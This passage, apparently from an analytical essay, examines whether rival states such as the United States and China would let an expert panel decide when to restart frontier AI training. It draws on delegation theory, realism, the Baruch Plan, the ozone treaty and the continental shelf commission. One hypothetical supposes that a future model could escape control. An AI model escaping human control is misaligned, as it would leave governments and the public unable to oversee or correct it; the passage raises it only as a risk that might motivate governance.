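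That could well happen in security. A bad ruling on fishing quotas reduces a country's catch, while a bad ruling on frontier training might leave it unable to defend itself or to make any later decision freely. Abbott and Snidal's explanation requires sovereignty costs to rise in this way, not just to be high.

Governments could also be less sure of the panel's leaning in security than in trade. A trade tribunal decides many cases, so governments can work out how it tends to rule. A resumption panel might take only one decision that matters, and companies or governments might put pressure on its members just before they took it, which would make their earlier reports a poor guide to how they would decide.

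The United States and China could call on experts who know about as much as any panel would. A small country with no AI industry could not, so under the model it should be much more willing to delegate. A halt therefore depends most on the governments with the least need for a panel's knowledge. They might still want a panel because their rivals would believe its findings.

Whether a government should delegate also depends on whether the panel's decision can be corrected later. Suppose a government that keeps the old limit loses 9 in the first year, because it misses out on training that might be safe. By the second year it has learned enough to reduce its loss to 1 a year, so it loses 13 over five years. If it delegates to a panel that leans by 2, it loses 4 a year while the panel's decision stands. If the government can correct that decision after one year, it loses 4 and then 1 in each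 of the next four years, or 8 in total, and should delegate. If nobody can correct the decision, it loses 20 over the five years and should refuse.

The result depends on the government being able to wait. If it would otherwise raise the limit itself based on a guess, it could also make a permanent mistake, possibly a larger one than the panel would make.

### One panel for two governments

A panel in a halt would have to serve at least two governments that want different things. Suppose that a second government, looking at the same evidence, would set the limit 4 steps higher than the first, or sixteen times as high. A panel that agrees completely with the first government leans by 4 against the second. If it moves up one step, it leans by 1 against the first and by 3 against the second. The two leanings always add up to at least 4, so any panel must lean by at least 2 against one of the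 governments, however carefully they screen its members.

A panel whose preferred limit is halfway between those of the two governments gives each a loss of 4. If each government compares this with the loss of s² from deciding alone, both accept the panel when s² is 9 and refuse it when their own agencies have cut s² to 3. Even when s² is 9, no panel is acceptable to both if their preferred limits are more than 6 steps apart.

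But in a halt neither government can set the limit alone. If they had no panel and set the limit halfway between their best guesses, each would expect to lose 13, of which 9 comes from not knowing the right limit and 4 from the compromise. With the halfway panel, each would expect to lose only 4. So two governments that disagree can both gain from sharing a panel, unless one of them prefers what would happen without it. A government content with the existing limit may well prefer that. Johnson and Urpelainen similarly find that states cannot delegate to their mutual benefit when they want outcomes too far apart and the opponents of change can block it.

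Disagreement between governments also makes a panel harder to control. If both must agree to overrule it, the panel can choose any limit between the two governments' preferred limits. Any change would make one government worse off, so that government would refuse to overrule the panel.

The two governments may not even know how much their preferences differ. *International Cooperation, Information Transmission, and Delegation* (Awad and Riquelme, 2024) presents a formal model in which states want to coordinate their policies and send costly signals about their preferences. In the model, states delegate to an international organisation only if their preferences are close enough and each is fairly sure what the others prefer.

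Each state has a reason to exaggerate because it wants everyone to coordinate on its own preferred outcome. In a simpler example than theirs, the panel sets the limit halfway between what the two governments say they want. If they honestly say 0 and 4, the panel chooses 2. If the second government says 8 instead, the panel chooses 4, its true preference. The first government can respond by saying −4, which returns the limit to 2. Neither has gained, and both may have spent heavily to make their claims convincing, for instance by building data centres they did not need.

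Awad and Riquelme find that delegation increases this temptation to misrepresent. The waste can outweigh the benefit of coordinating. The United States and China would have particular trouble meeting the requirement that states know each other's preferences. If one of them asked to extend a halt, the other could not easily tell whether the request came from fear of unsafe models or a desire for time to catch up.

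### Experts whom governments cannot replace

Governments sometimes give wide discretion to officials who openly disagree with them. When donors failed to force the six agencies to merge their AIDS programmes, they let the agencies' staff design the new organisation, UNAIDS. The staff gave each agency a permanent seat on the UNAIDS board, while the member states had to share 22 rotating seats. They also reserved seats for civil society groups, which no UN body had done before. A senior Dutch official complained that the staff had been "too powerful".

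Johnson and Urpelainen explain why the donors agreed to this. Officials who prefer the status quo and find the work burdensome have little reason to make an effort, but governments can motivate them by letting them shape the result. Such officials may get more discretion as their preferences move further from those of governments, the reverse of the ally principle. The UNEP staff were in a weaker position because they wanted to go further than the United States did and would have done the work anyway, so the United States could restrict them without losing their help.

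To see whether expertise matters more generally, Johnson and Urpelainen examined the origins of 180 randomly chosen intergovernmental organisations. They used keywords in each organisation's description, such as "satellite" or "forum", to judge how much expertise it needed. They then recorded whether states had designed it alone or with staff of older organisations. States alone designed 64 per cent of the 39 organisations that needed the least expertise, compared with 23 per cent of the 39 that needed the most. Staff had substantial discretion in 3 per cent of the first group and 21 per cent of the second.

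The relationship is modest, with a correlation of 0.27, and uneven. Staff had substantial discretion slightly more often in the middle group (25 per cent) than in the group that needed the most expertise. The difference between organisations designed with and without outside staff remained when Johnson and Urpelainen compared organisations from similar periods and fields. But these figures do not measure whether staff disagreed with governments, so the evidence that expertise can outweigh disagreement comes mainly from UNAIDS. The sample also leaves out every case in which governments refused to delegate and created nothing. Officials who design an organisation also have much less power than officials who take a security decision.

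During a halt, safety researchers who wanted it to continue would resemble the AIDS officials. Governments that hoped to restart would need these researchers to design and run the tests, and could not easily force them to do it well. The governments might have to offer the researchers a large say in the criteria for a restart, even if they kept the final vote for themselves. Researchers eager to restart would have less bargaining power, because they would want to do the work whatever the terms.

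## The view that rivalry between states rules delegation out

Realists explain international politics mainly by states' concern for power and survival. They think that two rival states would refuse to let a panel decide anything that could leave one of them weaker, even if both had agreed on the panel and its members were competent, honest and easy to replace. Realists start from anarchy, which here means only that no authority stands above states. A company whose supplier breaks a contract can go to a court backed by the police, but a state that keeps a treaty while its rival cheats has no comparable authority to turn to.

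In *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, Grieco (1988) argued against liberal institutionalists, who accepted that states live in anarchy but thought institutions could still help them cooperate. They treated cheating as the main obstacle, but Grieco thought this was only half of the problem. Anarchy also leaves states without guaranteed protection from attack, so a government must watch how strong the others are becoming even when they all keep their word.

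Realists argue that a government that lets a panel restart frontier training has entrusted its survival to people who cannot protect it. If a rival pulls far ahead after the restart and uses its lead to make threats, the panel can publish a report, but it has no army and cannot restore the government's lost position.

### Who gains more

An absolute gain is what a state gets from a deal, and a relative gain is how much more or less it gets than its partner. Grieco quotes the realist Kenneth Waltz, who wrote that insecure states have to ask "Who will gain more?" If two states split a gain two to one, the state with the larger share may use it to harm the other.

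Grieco expresses this as U = V − k(W − V), where U is the value a state places on a deal, V is its own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k is the weight it gives to the difference. Suppose raising the training limit tenfold would be worth 10 units to the United States, which has more chips, and 6 to China. If k is 1, China values the deal at 6 − 4 = 2 and accepts. If k is 2, China values it at 6 − 8 = −2 and prefers to continue the halt, although it would gain 6 units from a restart and nobody has cheated. Even if the panel is right that training at the higher limit is safe, its finding does not reduce the difference between the two countries' gains.

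In a passage that Lieshout quotes, Grieco concludes that a state will stay out of an arrangement, leave it or sharply limit its commitment if it thinks its partners are gaining more, even when its own gains are large. He describes states as "defensive positionalists", which fear that others will get ahead but do not necessarily want to get ahead themselves. He expects k, a state's sensitivity to gaps in gains, to be higher between old adversaries than between allies, and higher in security than in trade.

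Scholars disagree about how far this fear extends. Grieco thinks it also disrupts economic cooperation, and cites studies suggesting that European monetary union broke down in the 1970s partly because Britain, France, Ireland and Italy thought West Germany was gaining too much. Others expect it to matter only in security, where it would still count against a resumption panel.

Snidal raised a more serious objection by showing that relative gains impede cooperation between two states but matter much less when there are more than two competitors. A state that refuses a good deal with one rival may then fall behind others that accept similar deals. Frontier AI, however, is close to the two-state case. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) describes the United States and China as far ahead of everyone else.

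### How fast betrayal works and what it costs

Anarchy alone cannot explain why states delegate less on security than on trade, because they also trade under anarchy. Lipson (1984) makes this point in *International Cooperation in Economic and Security Affairs* and looks for an explanation in what happens to a state when its partner cheats.

He starts from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both cheat than if both comply. In an invented example, two states get 3 units each in a year when both comply and 1 each in a year when both cheat. If only one cheats, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

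If they played for only one year, both would cheat. Over many years, a cheater gains 2 extra units a year until its partner notices and stops complying, and after that it gets 2 units a year less than if both had kept complying. Let w be the weight a government gives to next year compared with this one, and n the number of years before its partner notices. The government does at least as well by complying if wⁿ is at least ½. A government with a w of 0.7 will comply if its partner would notice within a year, because 0.7 is more than ½. If noticing takes four years, 0.7⁴ is about 0.24, and the government cheats.

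Slow detection is therefore enough to ruin an agreement that would otherwise hold. Lipson describes the difficulty of monitoring as a recurring obstacle to security cooperation, and notes that opponents of the second Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty stressed this difficulty.

The example also assumes that the victim can still retaliate after it notices the violation. This is usually true in trade, where a government that finds its partner subsidising steel has lost some sales and can respond with a tariff. But a government that discovers a secret training run after the new model is working may face a rival that no longer needs to fear retaliation.

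A security dilemma arises when the steps one state takes to make itself safer make others less safe, so two governments with purely defensive aims may still end up in an arms race. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation under the security dilemma*, argues that states cooperate more readily when being exploited would do them little harm. Lipson thinks such situations are more common in economics.

Jervis later argued that security regimes, meaning shared rules that restrain states beyond their immediate interests, are much rarer than economic ones because security is more competitive, mistakes in it are harder to survive, and governments can seldom tell how much security they have or need. He also thought the superpowers' shared wish to avoid nuclear war was not enough to produce a security regime, because one side can prevent a war by giving way, and the other may exploit that caution.

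His best example of a working security regime was the Concert of Europe, under which the great powers restrained themselves for some years after the Napoleonic Wars. Lindley notes that scholars still dispute basic questions about the Concert. In any case, it was an arrangement among governments, with no independent body to make decisions for them.

### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed handing the most dangerous parts of atomic energy to an international authority. Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reproduces the speech in which Bernard Baruch, a financier representing the United States, presented the proposal to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission.

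The Atomic Development Authority would have managed every plant that made dangerous quantities of bomb material and owned what those plants produced. It would also have controlled the world's uranium and thorium, licensed and inspected less dangerous work, and held the sole right to research atomic explosives. Baruch wanted it to recruit staff for their proven competence. He also expected it to know more about atomic energy than any government, since otherwise it could not recognise misuse.

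One of its powers, deciding where the line between dangerous and non-dangerous activities lay, closely resembles the resumption decision. Baruch said that the line would have to move as science advanced, and that only the best-informed agency could determine its position. Nations could have carried out activities on the safe side under licence, so moving the line would have changed what they were allowed to do, much as raising a training threshold would.

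Under the UN Charter, each of the five great powers could veto penalties in the Security Council. Baruch demanded an exception for atomic energy: "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". He argued that there would be no time for long discussion, because a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months. The United States was therefore proposing to delegate technical decisions to the Authority and to pool decisions on punishment among governments.

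Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, presented a counter-proposal, which *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) compares with the earlier proposal. Gromyko called for a ban on atomic weapons and the destruction of existing ones within three months of the treaty's entry into force. Each state would punish violations under its own laws. Two committees under the Security Council would exchange information and oversee compliance, and the veto would remain.

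The historian David Holloway traces what came next through Stalin's papers in *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* (Wilson Center, 2020). American criticism that the Soviet proposals lacked international control was doing some damage, and in November Stalin approved an offer of special inspection bodies within the Security Council's framework. In December the 12-member commission voted 10 to 0 for a report that included Baruch's proposals, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan did not take effect, because the Soviet Union still had a veto in the Security Council. OSTI, an information office of the US Department of Energy, describes the plan as a dead letter by early 1947.

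### Sovereignty or distrust

Contemporaries often discussed the plan in terms of sovereignty. The Spectator (1946), a British magazine, wrote a week after Baruch's speech that effective control implied an authority to which every state must surrender sovereign rights. Baruch dismissed "narrow sovereignty" as a new name for isolation.

Historians put more weight on distrust and on each side's wish to have the bomb. Holloway points out that Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and quotes Gromyko's judgment, forty years later, that Stalin would never have given it up. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, Truman refused to surrender American weapons without guarantees that the Soviet Union could not build its own. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined, meaning it had more causes than were needed to produce it.

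The two governments distrusted each other, and each proposed an order of steps that would expose the other first. Under Baruch's plan, the United States would keep its bombs until the control system was operating, while the Soviet Union would have to open its uranium deposits to a survey near the start. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, observed that the Soviets held only two cards, American ignorance of their research and of their uranium, and that Baruch was asking to see both before the United States decided whether to go on playing. Gromyko's plan reversed the risk, since the Americans would disarm before they could be sure that nobody else was building a bomb.

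The dispute over the veto is harder to interpret, because either attachment to sovereignty or rivalry could explain the Soviet position. Wallace and other American critics of Baruch thought the veto made little difference, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could act outside the Council and even go to war. If so, the Soviet government was defending a legal right of little practical value, which looks like attachment to sovereignty for its own sake. But ten of the commission's 12 members had sided with the United States, and a government that expects its rival's friends to outvote it every time has good reason to want a veto, even if it cares little about sovereignty in the abstract.

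The American offer is also weaker evidence of willingness to delegate than it appears. Zaidi and Dafoe find that by the middle of 1946 the administration had given up whatever hope it had and was negotiating for propaganda purposes. A government risks little by making an offer it expects the other side to refuse. They also warn that the episode is a single observation, and that one large shock might have changed the outcome. It is therefore evidence of how rivalry can obstruct delegation, but not of how often it does.

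### The Security Council and its five exceptions

States did create one body with binding powers over security, the UN Security Council, the year before Baruch spoke. It can issue decisions that every UN member must obey. In Resolution 1373, for example, it ordered all states to act against the financing of terrorism. Guzman and Landsidle (2008), in *The Myth of International Delegation*, treat the Council as one of the very few consequential delegations, and perhaps the most important outside the European Union.

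The Security Council is a political organ, though, and Guzman and Landsidle exclude five states from their description. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each veto a substantive decision, so the Council cannot bind them against their will.

Realists can take this as confirmation. The great powers gave the Council power over other countries' security, but they were strong enough to insist on a veto, which kept them in control of their own. The other states accepted an authority they could not have kept out of their affairs anyway.

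Institutionalists reply that realism makes the Council's existence puzzling. Keohane and Martin (1995) ask why major states would invest resources in international institutions that do not matter. Ruggie recalls that American policymakers supported the United Nations, NATO and European unification after 1945, although realists opposed each one. This shows that powerful states want institutions, but not that they will obey them. Abbott and Snidal would also expect states to protect their sovereignty with a veto, so the veto is not evidence for one explanation over the other.

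If an agreement to halt training left the decision to resume to the Security Council, the effect of a veto would depend on the motion. Vetoing a motion to punish a state for training in secret would protect the violator, as Baruch feared. But Britain or France could also veto a motion to lift the limit, which would prolong the halt for American and Chinese companies.

### Inspection as early warning

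Institutionalists can answer the realists without relying on a world government, because a body that only inspects and reports can sustain cooperation by exposing cheating early. In the invented game above, cooperation survives when cheating is discovered within one year and fails when it goes unnoticed for four.

Grieco himself suggested that institutionalists wanting a hard test of their theory should look at military relations between East and West. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is such a case, although states concluded it after the Cold War. The United States, Russia and China belong to it. Guzman and Landsidle explain that any member may request a challenge inspection of another, and the accused state must let inspectors reach the site, or an agreed perimeter around it, within 108 hours of their arrival in the country. So rivals have agreed in advance to admit outsiders to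 places they might prefer to hide.

As of May 2003, however, no member had requested such an inspection, so the convention is better evidence of what rivals will sign than of what they will tolerate. The inspectors also only report. A council of member states judges whether there has been a breach, and the full conference of members decides how to respond. Stalin's offer of November 1946 would have set the same limit, allowing inspection but keeping a veto at the level above it.

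Inspection can threaten the state being inspected. Zaidi and Dafoe describe a trade-off in which monitoring thorough enough to reassure one side exposes the other's secrets and weak points. They doubt that any scheme in 1946 could have given the Americans enough information without the Soviet leadership seeing it as a threat to its own existence. Wilkinson and colleagues see a similar obstacle today, since China cannot accept verification that gives third parties access to its models' confidential parameters.

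Even perfect inspection would address only the fear of cheating. Rival states may still fear the result when a company starts a larger training run after the panel lifts the limit, even though this is not cheating. Inspectors could tell China exactly how far ahead American developers were, but that would not reduce the American lead.

### Where realists expect something different

All three explanations so far imply that the United States and China would refuse a panel with power over them. The explanations lead to different forecasts when one feature of the case changes.

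| Change to the case | If sovereignty costs are the reason | If agency loss is the reason | If rivalry is the reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| The panel always does what its mandate says | States still refuse, because an outsider decides | States accept | Rivals refuse if one would gain more |
| The members are close allies | States still hesitate | It depends on the panel | States accept more readily |
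| The state that gains more compensates the other | Little changes | Little changes | Rivals accept more readily |
| Governments apply a fixed rule themselves, with no panel | States accept more readily | The problem disappears | Rivals may still refuse |

Compensation has worked between friendly states in economic matters. Grieco gives the example of Norway, which grew more favorable to a proposed Nordic economic union in the late 1960s partly because Sweden offered most of the money for a bank to support Norwegian industry. In a halt, the equivalent might be a share in the leading country's chips or models. Money would do less to reassure a government that feared for its survival.

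Realists have the most trouble explaining why allies, too, rarely hand security decisions to independent bodies. If rivalry were the main obstacle, states that do not fear one another should often have done so. Guzman and Landsidle searched for significant delegations of any kind and found hardly any outside the European Union and the Security Council. Allies may have less need for such bodies. But their reluctance suggests that ending the rivalry between Washington and Beijing would not by itself persuade either government to let experts make security decisions.

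## The view that states will bind themselves to experts when they need to

Some scholars think a panel's independence, which the three explanations so far treat as a drawback, can be the reason to appoint one. A government that promises to stop frontier training until it is safe will later have strong reasons to restart early, and other governments know this. They may believe the promise more readily if an independent panel decides when training is safe.

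### Why a government might want an agent it cannot control

*Agents or Trustees?* (Alter, 2008) takes this idea from *Two Logics of Delegation* (Majone, 2001) and applies it to international courts. A government that delegates to save time and effort looks for a loyal agent and supervises it closely. A government that delegates in order to be believed should instead choose someone whose values visibly differ from its own, make that person hard to remove and then refrain from interfering. The agent needs this independence because one who has to follow a politician's orders does not make the politician's promises more believable.

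Public utilities face this problem domestically. *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems* (Majone 1998) explains that a water company cannot dig up its pipes and use them elsewhere. Once it has laid them, politicians may be tempted to win votes by forcing its prices below its long-run costs. A company that foresees this will invest too little or nothing. American cities regulated their own utilities throughout the nineteenth century, but between 1907 and 1922 nearly thirty states set up commissions to do it instead. Some economic historians think the states did so because investors did not trust the cities.

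Majone finds the same problem between states. Suppose several countries agree to impose heavy fines on industrial polluters, and each country's own regulator decides whom to prosecute. Each regulator will be tempted to go easy on domestic firms, and the other countries cannot easily tell leniency from honest judgment. Majone argues that this is why European governments gave their common institutions more power over environmental policy than a single market required.

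A halt on frontier training would have the same weakness if each government could restart once it judged training to be safe, because its rivals could not tell whether the judgment was sincere. If the treaty first required a panel to find training safe, a government that restarted without that finding would plainly be in breach. The panel could not physically stop it, but the government would lose its best excuse, that it had judged training to be safe.

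In a hypothetical example, a government values a halt that both sides keep at 10 units, a halt that its rival breaks early at −30, and no halt at 0. If it thinks the rival has a 40 per cent chance of breaking the halt early, the halt is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 30 = −6, and it refuses to join. If an expert panel cuts that chance to 10 per cent, the halt is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 30 = 6. The government should then join if it expects to lose less than 6 units to sovereignty costs and agency loss.

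Alter calls a body of this kind a trustee. Governments choose a trustee for its personal or professional reputation and authorise it to decide by its own best judgment or its profession's criteria. It acts for a beneficiary other than the governments that appointed it. For a resumption panel, the beneficiary might be everyone whom an unsafe model could harm. A trustee may be doing its job when it rules against those governments, whereas the same ruling from an ordinary agent would be a failure.

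Alter also argues that threats work poorly on trustees. As with any agent, governments must first agree on a punishment. Trustees who believe they are within their mandate may also accept a sanction rather than damage their professional reputation, and bullying a respected body can turn the public against the government that does it. States do create such bodies. By Alter's count, there were seven international courts in 1985 and 26 by 2008.

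### How much independence governments really allow

Franchino (2002) tested Majone's distinction between delegating for credibility and delegating for efficiency on 601 provisions of European Union legislation. If independence makes a promise believable, lawmakers should constrain the European Commission least when they delegate for credibility. Franchino found that, in general, they attached more legal constraints in those cases than when they delegated for efficiency. This suggests that governments seldom give trustees wide discretion, though it does not refute Majone, because a tight mandate may itself reassure people.

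Majone's own examples support the same conclusion. Germany's Cartel Office had more extensive powers than any other competition authority in Europe, but the economics minister overruled its decision against the merger of Daimler-Benz with MBB. Majone calls the case rather exceptional, but MBB made military aircraft and missiles, so the explanations based on security would predict the minister's intervention.

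International trustees are open to pressure too. *Agents, trustees, and international courts* (Elsig and Pollack, 2012) is a study of appointments to the Appellate Body, the WTO's highest court. Elsig and Pollack found that the process was deeply political and that governments increasingly backed candidates who shared their views. The United States later blocked every new appointment because it objected to the body's rulings, and by December 2019 too few members remained to hear appeals. Alter had expected that governments would have to act together to eliminate a trustee, but one government was able to do it alone because WTO members make appointments by consensus.

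Ginsburg, in *International Delegation and State Disaggregation*, explains why the benefits and drawbacks of trustees are hard to separate. No single country can easily control an international body, so it makes a promise more credible than a domestic body does, but it may also do things its founders dislike. Ginsburg cites a finding by Stefan Voigt that countries belonging to more international organisations have better risk ratings. This fits the theory, but it could also mean that stable countries join more organisations.

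States can also leave international bodies more easily than they can abolish domestic ones. According to Ginsburg, the United States has closed only one of its independent regulatory agencies, the Interstate Commerce Commission, in 1995. A domestic agency acquires interest groups that defend it, while many international organisations have died or lost members. Leaving is harder when membership brings many other benefits, as in the WTO. A treaty that only halted AI training would give its members no such reason to stay, unless its drafters tied it to something they valued, such as access to chips.

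### Governments that do not know their own interests

The second argument for optimism is that governments may not know what they want until experts tell them. Haas's *Introduction* (1992) calls a network of such experts an epistemic community. Its members share values, causal beliefs, tests for judging evidence, and a policy project that follows from these. Unlike a lobby, they would withdraw from the debate if the evidence undermined their causal beliefs.

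According to Haas, such a community gains influence when a crisis or a scientific discovery makes leaders realise that they do not understand a problem. They may know what could happen but not how likely it is, and they cannot tell which policy would serve their country or even their own careers. They turn to specialists, whose explanation of the problem can change what the government sees as its interests. If the specialists then get posts in ministries and international secretariats, their influence can outlast the crisis. Haas's examples include the ozone layer and nuclear arms control, where American and Soviet experts each shaped their own government's thinking.

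A halt would produce this kind of uncertainty. Grieco's calculation, in which China compares its own gain from a restart with the larger American gain, assumes that both governments know what they would gain. Suppose experts persuaded both that the next model would escape control and leave each side 50 units worse off. Their losses would be equal, so both would value a restart at −50, however much they cared about relative gains. The two governments would then fear the technology more than each other and have little reason to fight over who may restart first.

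Finke makes a related assumption that governments will give less weight to sovereignty if they believe more strongly in large-scale risk from AI. Finke cites nuclear inspection as a precedent. No international body had held that much control before, but states accepted it because they thought nuclear war would be unacceptable.

But experts have this effect only if they broadly agree. Haas notes that when the evidence is ambiguous and experts split into camps, politics tends to settle the issue. Finke expects that American and Chinese AI experts, if surveyed now on the main risks and remedies, would give many contradictory answers with no clear majority, though their answers might converge as the risks become clearer. Leaders may also consult experts for political reasons, such as justifying a decision they have already made or having someone to blame if it goes wrong.

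According to Haas, early studies of technical cooperation found that governments guarded their autonomy on technical issues as closely as on security. If that is generally true, calling the restart of training a technical matter would not make governments more willing to hand over the decision.

Even where Haas is right, experts do not need binding powers, because they work by persuading governments, which then decide for themselves. His theory therefore predicts that a respected panel on AI safety would have great influence, but it leaves open whether the panel's finding would lift the limit.

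### How the ozone treaty changes its limits

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which controls chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is often the first example people give of a treaty that follows science. UNEP's *Article 2* and *Article 6* set out how its limits change.

1. At least every four years, the parties assess whether the limits are still right. At least a year before each assessment, they convene panels of experts, choosing the members and setting the terms of reference.
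2. The panels report their conclusions to the parties within a year.
3. The secretariat sends out any proposed change at least six months before the meeting that will consider it.
4. The parties try to reach consensus. If they fail, they can adopt the change by two-thirds of those present and voting, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others.
5. The change binds every party, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after the parties receive formal notice.

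*Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, adopted by the Meeting of the Parties in 1995, tightened a limit on one group of chemicals just by replacing the words "Three point one" with "Two point eight". The number is a percentage of a country's 1989 consumption of chlorofluorocarbons, an older group of chemicals. For a country that had consumed 100,000 tonnes, this part of its allowance fell from 3,100 tonnes to 2,800. The new figure became binding without any parliament having to ratify it.

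The parties made that change, however, not the experts. The panels report and the parties vote, so the binding step is pooling. The voting rule also protects large groups of states. If 100 developing countries and 50 others vote, a proposal needs 100 votes in total and a majority in each group. It would fail even with 125 votes if only 25 of them came from the second group, because half is not a majority. Before an amendment published by UNEP replaced the original rule, the two-thirds majority had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the chemicals. The biggest users together could therefore have blocked a change that every other party wanted.

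The parties also limited what they can decide by vote. They can adjust the figures and dates for chemicals the treaty already covers, but adding a new chemical takes a formal amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. A state that joined in 1987 therefore accepted that others might speed up its cuts in listed chemicals, but kept the right to refuse controls on new ones.

An outvoted state can leave the treaty, but only with a year's notice, and an adjustment normally takes effect in six months. States have therefore formally accepted that a majority can bind them before they can get out. But they have always adopted adjustments by consensus, so nobody knows how a great power would react to losing a vote.

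A halt could copy this procedure almost exactly, with a panel reporting every few years and governments voting to adjust the threshold. The company with its chips ready and its rivals would then all have months of warning instead of sudden permission to train. But a state that loses a vote on frontier training may fear for its security, whereas losing a vote on ozone only means it has to replace some refrigerants sooner than it would like.

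### Who draws the edge of the continental shelf

The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea gives experts a more direct role in a binding result. Every coastal state has exclusive rights to the oil, gas and minerals of the seabed up to 200 nautical miles from its coast. Article 76 lets a state claim seabed farther out where its continent continues under the sea beyond that distance.

The article includes formulas for finding the edge of the shelf. Under one of them, the seabed counts as part of the shelf if the sediment is at least 1 per cent as thick as the distance back to the foot of the continental slope. At 100 nautical miles from the foot, the sediment must be at least one nautical mile (about 1.85 kilometres) thick. Other rules limit how far any claim can extend.

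A state that wants the extra seabed surveys it and submits its data to the Commission on the Limits of the Continental Shelf. The commission's 21 members are specialists in geology, geophysics or hydrography. The states elect them, but they serve in a personal capacity. They check the data and approve recommendations by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting. The state then draws its own line. If the line is based on the recommendations, it becomes final and binding without a vote by governments.

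The commission is the best example so far of experts whose judgment decides whether a claim will stand, but governments kept several powers for themselves. Only the coastal state can submit a case. If it disagrees with the recommendations, it can make a revised or new submission as often as it likes. The commission has no authority over the boundary between neighbours whose shelves overlap.

The most important restriction is that any state with a rival claim can, in effect, stop the commission's experts from starting work. Under its own rules, the commission does not consider a submission involving a land or maritime dispute unless all the states in the dispute consent. When Malaysia and Vietnam made a joint submission for part of the South China Sea in 2009, China objected and the commission put the submission aside.

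Where no state objects, the commission's experts have had real influence even over a great power. Russia submitted a claim to a large part of the Arctic seabed in 2001. The commission asked for a revised submission the next year, and Russia collected data for more than a decade before resubmitting in 2015. Russia could have set the boundary itself without waiting, but other states would have had little reason to respect it. Trustee theory predicts this behavior, since Russia needed a judgment it did not control.

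The United States has never joined the convention. In December 2023 it announced the outer limits of its extended shelf, an area of about one million square kilometres. It used the formulas in Article 76 but had no recommendations from the commission, so it accepted the experts' method without letting them judge its claim. The other government that matters most to a halt has used the rule that keeps the experts out of disputes.

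The commission also has an easier question to answer than a resumption panel would. States wrote the formulas into the treaty before they submitted any data, and testing sediment does not change it. No comparable formula exists for safe training, and developers would have a strong incentive to build models that pass whatever test the panel chose.

### The American rejection of the health regulations

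Ginsburg lists public health and the environment among the fields where international delegation is especially common, because both need expert knowledge in conditions that change quickly. But a government may object to an expert body on sovereignty grounds even when the body can only advise.

The International Health Regulations bind almost every country to report dangerous outbreaks and to maintain the means of detecting them. The Director-General of the World Health Organization (WHO) can declare an international emergency after hearing a committee of experts, even if the country where the outbreak began objects. The declaration establishes that an emergency exists, but the regulations define the temporary recommendations that follow it, on matters such as travel and trade, as non-binding advice.

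In June 2024 the WHO's member states adopted amendments to the International Health Regulations by consensus. Among other things, these created a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", set up a committee to help states carry out the regulations, and added handling misinformation to the capacities countries should develop. The amendments would bind every state that did not reject them in time.

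The United States rejected the 2024 amendments to the International Health Regulations on 18 July 2025, the day before the deadline. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, said that they opened the way to propaganda and censorship like that of the Covid-19 pandemic, and that the WHO would be able to order lockdowns and travel restrictions. He also said that the country could cooperate with others without giving up its sovereignty. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, objected that the amendments' wording was vague and broad and could lead to international responses guided by political ideas such as solidarity.

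The WHO's Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, regretted the decision. He replied that the amendments respected the sovereignty of member states, which had negotiated them, and that the WHO had no power to impose lockdowns or similar measures.

The WHO was right about lockdowns, because its recommendations are still advice. But the regulations are binding, so the American government had a real choice about whether to take on new duties. The rejection followed the administration's decision in January 2025 to leave the WHO, so it is hard to say how much the amendments themselves mattered. Most other countries accepted them, and they came into force that September.

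The episode still weakens the idea that governments will accept experts who cannot give orders. A WHO recommendation, like the UN committee's comment on Guantanamo Bay, can put pressure on a government without binding it, and voters may not distinguish advice from a command. A panel that reported annually on whether frontier training was safe could meet the same hostility, particularly in a country whose companies were losing money because of the halt.

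### Conditions that a restart would and would not meet

The ozone treaty and the shelf commission produce binding results that depend on expert work. The table compares the conditions under which they do so with those of a decision to restart training.

| Condition | Ozone limits | Continental shelf | Restart of frontier training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each state gains if others trust the result | Yes, because others cut their use too | Yes, because others respect the claim | Yes |
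| Governments take the last formal step | Yes, by voting | Yes, the coastal state draws the line | Possible |
| Experts agree on how to judge the evidence | Largely | Yes, by formulas in the treaty | Not yet |
| A wrong decision would not endanger a state | Yes | Yes, since disputed areas are left out | No, at least for the leading states |

The first condition is central to trustee theory, and a halt meets it well. The third could change with research. The fourth is the most serious obstacle, because the shelf commission can work among rival states only by avoiding the areas they dispute. A resumption panel could not do the same, because if it had to stop whenever a party disputed the case, every party would have a veto.

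The list does not include the ability to correct a mistake, because continental shelf limits are permanent once they are final. States accept this because the most they can lose from a mistake is some seabed, whereas they could lose more from a mistaken restart.

Like Hathaway's argument from consent, trustee theory makes a better case for a panel that can prolong a halt than for one that can end it. To relieve the fear of an early restart, the panel must be able to withhold a finding that a restart requires, but it does not need the power to order the restart. Governments could require the panel's approval and still hold their own vote afterwards. Finke similarly prefers to leave the final word with governments, proposing that a new organisation draft the conditions for relaxing a limit and that the parties have to agree to them, which Finke expects to prevent conditions that are too lax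 or too strict. Requiring both approval and a vote would make an early restart much less likely, but one government's refusal could then prolong the halt long after the panel had found training safe.

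## How much states delegate on security, and what inspectors may decide

If sovereignty costs determine how much states delegate, states should delegate less on security than on other subjects. If states instead delegate to make their promises believable, they should do so wherever cheating is a serious danger, including on weapons. Several political scientists have tested such claims by counting treaty provisions.

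### A random sample of treaties

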